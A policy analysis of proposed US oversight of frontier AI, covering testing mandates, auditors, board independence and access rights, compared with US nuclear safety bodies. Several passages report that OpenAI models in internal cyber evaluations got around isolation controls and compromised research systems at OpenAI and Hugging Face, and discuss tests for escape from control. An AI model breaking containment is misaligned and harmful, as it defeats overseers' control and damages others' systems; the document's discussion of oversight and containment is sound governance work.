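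Testing a model shortly before release also misses much of what happens inside the company. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper by OpenAI, describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Because the harm came from internal testing, a check just before public release could have come too late.

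*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The paper recommends that auditors look at the whole organisation, including how it uses its own models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

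Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had allowed 90 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST were to build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. TechTarget (2026) expected the benchmark to identify models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own.

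The order is therefore narrower than CAISI's agreements, which also cover biological and chemical weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service report of 9 July, summarised by Legis1 (2026), the order shifts federal policy towards cybersecurity and national security and away from broader safety concerns.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reported that a separate clause rules out any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. AI companies had argued that compulsory testing would slow them down, help Chinese competitors that face no such requirement, and set a precedent for the government deciding what they may release. The Next Web pointed out that this concession lets a company in a hurry to ship opt out. TechTarget was less sure that companies would feel free to refuse, especially those that have or want federal contracts.

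Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the executive order's voluntary cyber reviews a positive step and asked Congress to make them mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Warner's S.5061, introduced the following month, would do something similar.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework at the start of August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many of the framework's details were confidential, and the White House had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains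 hidden* (CBS News, 2026). There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to score below it. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rest of the framework, such as what happens to a model that worries the testers.

The review may also have become less voluntary than the order suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the MONITOR Act, a December bill by Senator Adam Schiff that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the government is running something like a licensing system under an order that disclaims one. Unlike a company refused a reactor permit, a developer refused approval under that system would have no published rules to consult.

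### The Hawley–Blumenthal programme

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Developers would have to take part and give the department what it asked for. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

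The programme's staff would run standardised and classified tests, including red-teaming, to estimate the chance of events such as a model escaping human control or an enemy turning it into a weapon. The bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within about a year, based on the test results.

S.5616 would have borrowed staff from the Energy Department because the department's laboratories have long experience with weapons and secrecy. Congress created DNFSB to watch that department, because the Secretary both runs and regulates the nuclear weapons sites. The conflict would be much smaller in AI testing, since the department does not sell frontier models. Still, the bill would not create an outside committee to question the department's tests.

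On 7 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that include a testing role for the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan had earlier published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, and the new bill turned one part of it into legislative text (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

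The bill would leave most inspections to private organisations. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the largest developers would have to retain and pay one. California's SB 813 also calls its assessors IVOs, but it does not require developers to use them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. What it must do depends on its size:

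| Developer | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI spending in the past 36 months | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

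The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. An IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough, and would assess the company's management, its monitoring of risks and its response to the risks it found. It would report at least every six months and cover models used only inside the company, so an escape like the one at OpenAI would fall within its remit. An IVO would be closer to ACRS than to an ordinary auditor because it would be free to say that a company's standards are too low.

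A company must exceed both financial thresholds to count as very large. A start-up that had spent $10 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would not need an IVO. If its revenue were $50 million or less, it would not need the yearly audit either. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them, so closing this gap would take another act of Congress.

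#### The standard an IVO would apply

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Help that consists only of information available elsewhere does not count.

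An IVO would then assess whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill considers these levels met when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Weighing a model's benefits against its risks is an unusual test for a safety assessor. DNFSB bases its recommendations on the "adequate protection of public health and safety", and the usefulness of a plutonium plant does not make a weak fire barrier adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very useful model could carry more risk than a less useful one. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deliberate epidemic, and two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, which might narrow the differences, but the bill itself does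 not provide a method for making the comparison.

#### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to issue rules on three subjects: what a developer's safety framework must contain, how IVOs are licensed, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this authority as narrow. The Under Secretary would also receive reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours and keep a register of large developers, and could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

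The bill does little to build an office to do this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's position exists because of a single line in the bill's definitions, which has the Commerce Secretary appoint the official. S.5616 would also have put an under secretary in charge of AI safety, but it gave that official a named office and other agencies' staff to draw on. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary starting with no staff would have six months to write the rules for an industry of assessors that barely exists.

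#### How an IVO would get and lose its licence

An organisation seeking a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would set out the organisation's benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer had made them, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. It would also name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

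As under California's law, each applicant would propose its own methods, but here a federal official would have to approve them one by one and could set a minimum for all.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of several faults:

- the plan was materially misleading, or the IVO had departed from it in a way that seriously harmed its work;
- the IVO was no longer independent of the industry, or had not met its duties under the act;
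- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a model it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.

Under an exception to the last ground, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, even when the client would prefer that it didn't. It might also encourage reports with so many cautious recommendations that the important one is hard to find.

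An IVO's main risk would be losing its licence. The bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from the IVO's willful misconduct. The injured person would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Protecting assessors is easier to defend than protecting developers, which SB 813 originally did, because few firms would take on this work if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But careless work that fell short of willful misconduct would go unpunished unless the Under Secretary noticed it.

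GAO would report each year on how many IVOs were licensed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry. These reports would give Congress some warning of problems in the market for assessors.

#### The expert panels

The closest thing in the bill to ACRS is a provision, a few lines long, on expert panels. It would require the licensing rules to include procedures for forming these panels, each focused on one or more specific catastrophic risks, to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons, for example, might advise that an applicant's tests were too easy to show whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

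Like ACRS, such a panel would give a regulator expert advice that the regulator could reject. But it would advise on who may assess models, whereas ACRS examines reactor designs. ACRS's reviews are also compulsory, while the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary decide when to form a panel and how long it lasts. A permanent panel that also read the IVOs' reports would be much more like ACRS.

#### What has become of the bill

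In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside the systems where its developer put it (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By early December, Trahan had proposed a revised version.

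Hashim and colleagues count the FRONTIER Act among three serious bills on frontier AI and consider it the least prescriptive. The others are Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each of the three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's July text already allowed emergency orders. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had promoted it in July as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. On this description, the leading bills in Congress would now create bodies more like the NRC than ACRS.

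#### OpenAI's support for audits

On the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published a blueprint that went well beyond it. The company asked for a binding national framework, mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step".

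Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared alongside the Obernolte–Trahan draft, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. OpenAI repeated the main idea after the Hugging Face break-in, calling for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments.

This support matters because OpenAI would almost certainly have to retain an IVO under the July text. But OpenAI is supporting the principle of an audit, and the arguments over SB 813 were mostly about who writes the standard, who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report. A company can sincerely favour independent audits and still oppose a particular answer to any of these questions.

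### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, draws on nuclear safety more directly than any of the bills. It proposes a common scale of AI hazards and a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models.

The scale follows the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The department's categories depend on whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site, across it, or only near the accident, and each category requires its own safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would develop similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check the levels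 against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Six months is a short time to sort models into categories, which is the hardest part of the plan. Engineers can largely determine a building's category by measuring the radioactive material in it, but no single measurement does the same for a model. A model's computing power is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what it can do, and new tools or further training can make the same model more dangerous.

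The examiners would have full access to a company's facilities and models, and would monitor safeguards while the company was building a model. The paper's precedents are federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing contract staff inside weapons factories. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation. DNFSB's resident inspectors do similar work at the weapons sites, but they report to the Board. The framework has no such board and does not name the agency that would employ the examiners.

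*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account from Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows in more detail how this might work. Morgan Plummer, the group's vice president for policy design, imagines a company called Unicorn AI with a resident team of 10 to 12 people, like the Federal Reserve supervisors at the largest banks. They read internal test results and records of who raised which concern with whom. Because they are there every day, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, and ask why.

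Plummer assigns model testing to a separate team from a national laboratory. The team has 30 days to examine each new model before the company uses it internally, and it tests the version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. In the story, the team uses its own tools and finds that the model is better at hacking than the company's tests had shown. The resident examiners could have missed this even after reading every company document, and the laboratory team would not have known that the company had begun to hurry its evaluations. The story cannot show that real examiners would be so alert, but it is a good argument for having both groups.

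### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz blocked the bill for an AI Safety Board, Trump met the heads of several large technology companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, lists the four things the companies committed themselves to:

- strong internal controls;
- dedicated internal oversight;
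- independent external auditing;
- supervision by the company's board.

They also promised to pay attention to cybersecurity and biosecurity and to cooperate on safety standards as these develop. Only the auditing would have outsiders check a company's work.

Steinbock is a hostile commentator, but his main objection, that the accord has no effective means of enforcement, is consistent with Trump's own description of it as "morally binding". Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made the same point to Senate leaders about the companies' existing promises, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted compulsory, independent audits under government safety standards.

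The administration has since become more specific about audits. In early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. The companies will have to choose auditors without an official register. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and California's criteria for its own IVOs are not due until January 2028.

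## Who sits on the body and who can remove them

An oversight body's independence depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who pays for the work, and whether members may have ties to the organisations they review. A body can be independent in some of these ways but not others. The staff of CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, take no money from AI companies, but the administration can replace their director at will. An independent verification organization (IVO) under the FRONTIER Act would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, but would then depend on fees from the developer it assessed.

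Good rules on all four points do not guarantee that an oversight body will work. Both nuclear committees have weakened since 2023, even though Congress has not repealed any part of the laws that created them.

### The reactor committee keeps its seats and loses some of its work

The NRC's commissioners appoint ACRS members to four-year terms. The Atomic Energy Act sets a maximum of fifteen members but no minimum, requires no particular expertise, and gives members no protection from dismissal. These rules give the committee little formal independence from the commissioners it advises, but it spends most of its time questioning applicants and NRC staff, who cannot appoint or remove its members.

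The NRC funds the committee from its budget, most of which it recovers in fees from the companies it regulates. The industry money is less of a concern because the fees are compulsory. A power company that dislikes one of the committee's letters cannot stop paying or go to a different committee.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, targeted the committee's workload without changing its seats or appointments. According to the NRC, the order reduces the committee's functions to the minimum required by statute and limits its reviews to issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". The agency concluded that this minimum consists of reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The commissioners may still refer other work to the committee.

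The clearest change in practice is that one member now screens a document that everyone used to read, as the committee's chairman described in June 2026. The Clinch River review went ahead in full because the law requires it, but the committee has lost much of its freedom to take up a subject simply because its members are worried about it. Some of that may be a sensible saving, and nobody has published a measure of what the committee now misses. This matters to anyone drafting an AI board because an executive order could cut the committee's optional work but not the duties Congress had written into law.

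### The defense board has one member left

Congress gave DNFSB stronger rules. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and no more than three may belong to the same party. They may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either. Past employment is allowed. Patricia Lee, the one remaining member, is a former executive of the Savannah River National Laboratory, according to Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog’s future*. Banning past employees would be hard, because few people learn how a plutonium plant works without working for the department or a contractor.

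The shortage of members is partly a side effect of fixing an earlier problem. GAO recounts that two outside assessments in 2018 traced the agency's troubles to "a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among Board members". Staff engagement and satisfaction scored about 39 out of 100 in 2017. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress stopped members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. DNFSB officials told GAO that the aim was to move out members who would not cooperate. All the members from 2018 have since left, and the staff score reached 70 in 2024.

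Members left faster than they were replaced. A term lasts five years and starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. Both members serving in 2025 said their nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year. Lee took office nearly two years into a term and cannot serve a second.

The Board last had all five members in 2017. It fell below its quorum of three from October 2023 to July 2024, and again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, as DNFSB (2025) announced. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended on 18 October. Members can stay past the end of their terms only to preserve a quorum, which the Board had already lost. His departure left Lee as the only member. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) gives October 2027 as the end of Lee's term. Lee was still the only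 member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on a website critical of the nuclear industry.

The Board has been unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings since the end of January 2026, when it had gone a year without a quorum. Its engineers and resident inspectors continue to work, but their findings are now only non-binding advice.

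In 2025, Energy Department officials told GAO that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it. But in an April letter to the Energy Secretary, DNFSB (2026) reported that some of the department's career officials had left requests unanswered and blamed the Board's lack of a quorum. Lee, who signed the letter, wrote that the department's legal duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has. Lee is probably right about the law, but the officials' excuse shows how vacancies can weaken even powers that do not formally depend on the number of members.

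It is unclear whether anyone set out to disable the Board. Senate Democrats (2026) listed it among the bipartisan bodies that Trump had failed to fill, but it first lost its quorum under Biden. When Summers left, he told Exchange Monitor there were "some strong indications that the administration supports the board", and the White House was seeking a larger budget for it. A larger budget can pay for more engineers, but the Board needs new members before it can make recommendations again.

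GAO's September 2025 review of the Board's management found that the Board had mostly fixed the problems it could. It had fully addressed all seven of GAO's earlier recommendations, all 19 from its Inspector General and 10 of 15 from the National Academy of Public Administration. One of the remaining five was to refresh the Board's membership, which the Board has no power to do. Others were within its control. Its staffing plan took 18 months to write and still did not assign anyone to carry out the plan's goals, and almost 60 percent of its roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024. GAO made one new recommendation, to complete the staffing plan.

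### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to be able to bar the president from dismissing the heads of some agencies without a good reason. The president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a six-to-three decision that overruled a 1935 precedent. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the ruling covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

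Licensing reactors is clearly an executive power, so under the ruling the president can very probably dismiss the NRC commissioners who appoint ACRS. If Congress created a federal AI commission that could block model releases, it could not stop the president from dismissing those commissioners either. A board that only gave advice might fall outside the ruling. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI body authority and protecting its members from dismissal.

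In practice, advisers have little protection from removal. In April 2026 the White House removed members of the National Science Board, an expert body that Congress created in 1950. One of those removed, the Vanderbilt University physicist Keivan Stassun, said in NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat* that the White House had given no reason.

### Seats on the two AI boards

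Two of the proposed AI boards, California's Board of Frontier Models and Warner's AI Risk Board, treat industry ties in opposite ways. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have kept anyone with money at stake off the Board. The U.S. Senate bill, S.5061, would invite developers' own experts to sit on the AI Risk Board and manage their conflicts of interest afterwards.

| | Board of Frontier Models | AI Risk Board |
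| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Nine | Not fixed; at least five agency appointees, plus outside experts |
| Who appoints | Governor (five, with state Senate confirmation), Speaker of the Assembly (two), Senate Rules Committee (two) | The Commerce and Treasury Secretaries and the heads of NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency; the Commerce Secretary also picks the outside experts |
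| Industry seats | One for the AI industry and one for the open-source community | Experts affiliated with developers, number not fixed |
| Length of service | Up to eight consecutive years | Up to three years, renewable once |
| Grounds for removal | None needed | Breaking the conflict-of-interest policy, or lacking access to classified information |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in a company the Board regulates | Allowed, with public disclosure and recusal |

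The California bill reserved three of the governor's seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker's two seats would have gone to academics who study AI. The seat for the AI industry seems to conflict with the ban on financial interests, since no one who drew a salary from OpenAI or held its shares could have taken it. It would presumably have gone to someone from a smaller company that the bill did not cover.

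Members also had to be free of outside influence and take instructions from nobody, yet they served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them. The governor could have influenced a majority of the Board without giving instructions, because five of the nine members could be dismissed by the governor alone. Splitting the appointments three ways would have helped a little, since no single official could have replaced the whole Board.

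Warner's bill also lets the Commerce Secretary force a member's removal by restricting that person's access to classified information. The Secretary must decide whether to do so within 60 days of the member's first appointment, and the Board must remove anyone the Secretary restricts. The bill lists no grounds for the decision. The Secretary could in effect reject a member whom the National Security Agency had chosen.

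The bill handles vacancies better. If a member left before the end of a term, the chair would nominate a successor, from the same category as far as practicable, and the other members would vote. If a term was about to expire, the Board would have to vote on the seat at least 90 days before it ended. With a rule like that, the DNFSB might never have lost its quorum. The drawback is that members who work for developers would help choose other members.

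#### What recusal can and cannot do

Members of the Risk Board would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties. They could not take part in discussions or votes from which they or their employer "would directly and materially benefit". This rule works well when a decision concerns one company. If the Board were judging a Google model, for example, Google's employee would sit out the discussion and the vote.

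The Board would decide which capabilities count as dangerous, what developers should disclose about their models and how much they should spend on safety research, but it would not judge individual models. A lenient decision on any of these three questions would save every developer money. A developer's employee could vote on all of them if "directly" is read narrowly, but on almost nothing if it is read broadly. The Board would write the detailed policy itself, so members with conflicts would have a say in which reading it adopted.

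Much of the knowledge of how the newest models behave is held within the companies that train them, and a board without it might write standards that no one could apply. This is a strong reason to consult developers' experts, but a weaker reason to give them votes.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has no members with fixed terms, and no statute protects its director from removal. In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to have a former Anthropic researcher run the centre (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took the job and left after three months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since also served as its acting director.

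In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

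ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, cited two anonymous former government officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

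A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House did not respond to specific questions but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

Better coordination is a believable motive. If a test shows that a model can hack into power stations, the people who run national cyber policy should hear about it quickly. But sending them the results would achieve that without putting them in charge of the testers. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but because the reporting line is informal, outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

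### When the developer pays its assessor

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be more independent of the president than CAISSI is, though a Commerce Department official would license them. However, their income would depend on the companies they were supposed to criticise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers who fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

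Concentration in the industry would make this worse, because few developers are large enough to need an IVO and an assessor might have only one, two or three clients. An assessor that the Under Secretary for AI Security found independent of the industry when it was licensed could still go out of business if it lost a client.

The bill's safeguards against this are the Under Secretary's check on independence before licensing, the threat of losing the licence, and GAO's yearly reports.

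Revocation is the most useful of these, because it gives an assessor something to fear besides an angry client. But a client can complain right away, while the Under Secretary may discover a lenient assessment only after an accident, if at all. An official would also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were few other assessors, because the developer could be left without one. GAO's reports would help Congress notice a pattern across the industry but would come too late to correct a particular assessment. A simpler remedy would be to have the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and collect the fees. Developers would still pay, but they could no longer reward a lenient assessor.

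### A regulator on the FINRA pattern

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would submit frontier models to the new body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

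A single body funded by all the developers would remove the worst feature of the IVO market, since no company could shop around for a friendlier tester. It would not be limited to $10 million a year, and it could offer salaries closer to those at the companies where expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly concentrated, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article. The article's three writers, including a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, think the general form could work.

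One concern about an AI oversight body is who would control it. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but critics describe a "composition drift" in which the public governors' interests change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to accept standards from a body funded by American companies.

Another weakness of the comparison with stockbroking is that FINRA oversees thousands of firms and could lose almost any one of them with little effect on its income, while a frontier AI body might depend on five or six companies for nearly all of its income. If two of those companies objected to a test, the body's managers would have to take the objection seriously.

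The three writers would use only neutral, non-industry money to fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would have developers pay for shared testing equipment. This division seems right because a company gains far more from a lenient standard than from a badly built test computer. But it means the most sensitive part of the work would again need money from Congress or a foundation.

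### Recused employees or dismissible officials?

Suppose one board consisted of developers' employees who recused themselves from decisions about their own company, and another of officials whom the president could dismiss without giving a reason. Which board was more independent would depend on what they had to decide.

If the boards reviewed models one at a time, recusal would stop members from voting on their own company's models, but not on their competitors'. If OpenAI's employee were recused, people from Anthropic and Google would vote on when a rival could release its product. They would gain from a delay, but they would also know that OpenAI's employee would later vote on their models. That might make them too harsh or too lenient for reasons that have little to do with safety. The officials would have no product to protect, although some might hope for a job at a developer later.

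Government officials would be less reliable members than Google's employees when a finding embarrassed the administration. A president who had just praised a model, or wanted it for the armed forces, could dismiss the officials for calling it dangerous. Google's employees would not face that risk because the president cannot fire them, though the company might still pressure them if it wanted federal contracts.

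Warner's Risk Board would write only general standards, and for those, officials seem clearly better members than developers' employees. Recusal helps least when every developer shares the same interest, and outsiders would struggle to spot a slightly weak standard. Reporters and senators can at least ask about a dismissal because it is public, though DNFSB's empty seats and CAISSI's informal reporting line show that an administration has less visible ways to influence a body. S.5061 would put both kinds of member on one board without setting the number of each. The bill doesn't cap developers' share of the seats or limit their employees to speaking without a vote, though either change would have little downside.

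## The right to see models, records and staff

Even an independent body can fail if the organisation under review decides what that body sees. An information right is meant to prevent this. It is a legal entitlement to see models, records, sites or staff, with a penalty for refusal. Its value depends on what it covers, when it applies, who holds it and how severe the penalty is.

The scope of the right of access matters because a model and a company's records reveal different things. An assessor who holds the weights can run the model in private and try attacks that the developer never considered, but needs records and interviews to learn what the developer's own tests found or which employee objected to the release. An assessor with only records and interviews must take the developer's tests on trust.

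The timing of access determines which failures an outsider can catch. A right that begins three weeks before release does not cover a model that the company uses only internally. It also matters who holds the right, because one agency may not share what it learns with another. If there is no penalty for refusing, a company can treat a demand for access as optional.

Voluntary access, such as under CAISI's testing agreements, can be as broad as access by right, but the developer can withdraw it. A tester who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to ask for less, even if the developer never makes a threat.

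### The defense board and Order 140.1

The DNFSB has some of the broadest access rights of any body compared here. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Secretary must give it prompt and unfettered access to whatever sites, staff and information "the Board considers necessary". The quoted phrase is the most valuable part because it lets the Board decide what it needs.

The U.S. Code also entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work, even though Congress excluded the safety of those weapons from its functions. For example, an engineer checking a building where workers dismantle warheads may need to know what the warheads contain.

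An older version of the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* used the weaker phrase "ready access". In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1 on how its staff and contractors should deal with the Board. The order restricted the Board's access to buildings that the department rated as less hazardous, and let officials withhold documents written before the department had made a decision. The Board held public hearings on the order and argued that it conflicted with the law.

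The restriction on access to buildings was the more troubling of the two, because a building's hazard category depends on the department's own estimate of how much harm an accident could do. If that estimate was too low, the order could keep out the engineers who might have noticed the error. The department had a better case for withholding unfinished documents, since officials may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their drafts. But a safety board that sees only final decisions can't object until changing them has become expensive.

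Congress sided with the Board in December 2019. It replaced "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" and added that the right applies "without regard to the hazard or risk category" of a facility, as the notes in the U.S. Code (2023) record. To address the worry about drafts, it barred the Board from publishing legally protected information, including internal deliberations. It also required the Board to tell the congressional defense committees twice a year which of its written requests the department has denied, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2286c*, an annotated copy of the law. The Secretary must report the denials too, and give reasons.

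The amended law still does not fine a Secretary who refuses access. The Board's remedy is to complain to Congress, which controls the department's budget but may have other priorities. Patricia Lee's letter of April 2026 described requests that officials had not answered, and a post that year on the website nuclear-news reported that the department had again denied the Board access.

The Board can also issue subpoenas. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, the chair or a member the chair designates must sign them, and they can require witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country at a hearing. But the Board cannot hold hearings without a quorum, so this power is probably of little use now.

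Another gap is that the private contractors that run most of the weapons sites must cooperate only "to the extent provided in such contract or otherwise with the contractor's consent", according to the copy of the law at Congress.wiki. The department writes those contracts, so it can decide how much cooperation to require. An AI law that bound only the developer could have the same problem, since another company may own the computers on which the model was trained.

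### How the reactor committee manages with less

ACRS has much weaker formal rights. Section 29 of the Atomic Energy Act does not let its members enter a plant or summon an engineer. They read applicants' required filings and what the NRC staff write about them, and ask questions at meetings.

A nuclear safety committee can usually get the information it needs because the applicant wants a permit, and withholding information can delay that permit. If TVA had refused to explain how the isolation condenser at Clinch River relieves pressure, the committee could have reported that it was unable to judge the design. The NRC could then have held the permit until TVA answered, delaying TVA's project.

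A committee like ACRS would have less power over AI models that needed no licence, because the developer could ignore its questions and release the model anyway. An AI law without licensing needs another way to make developers answer, usually a fine or a court order.
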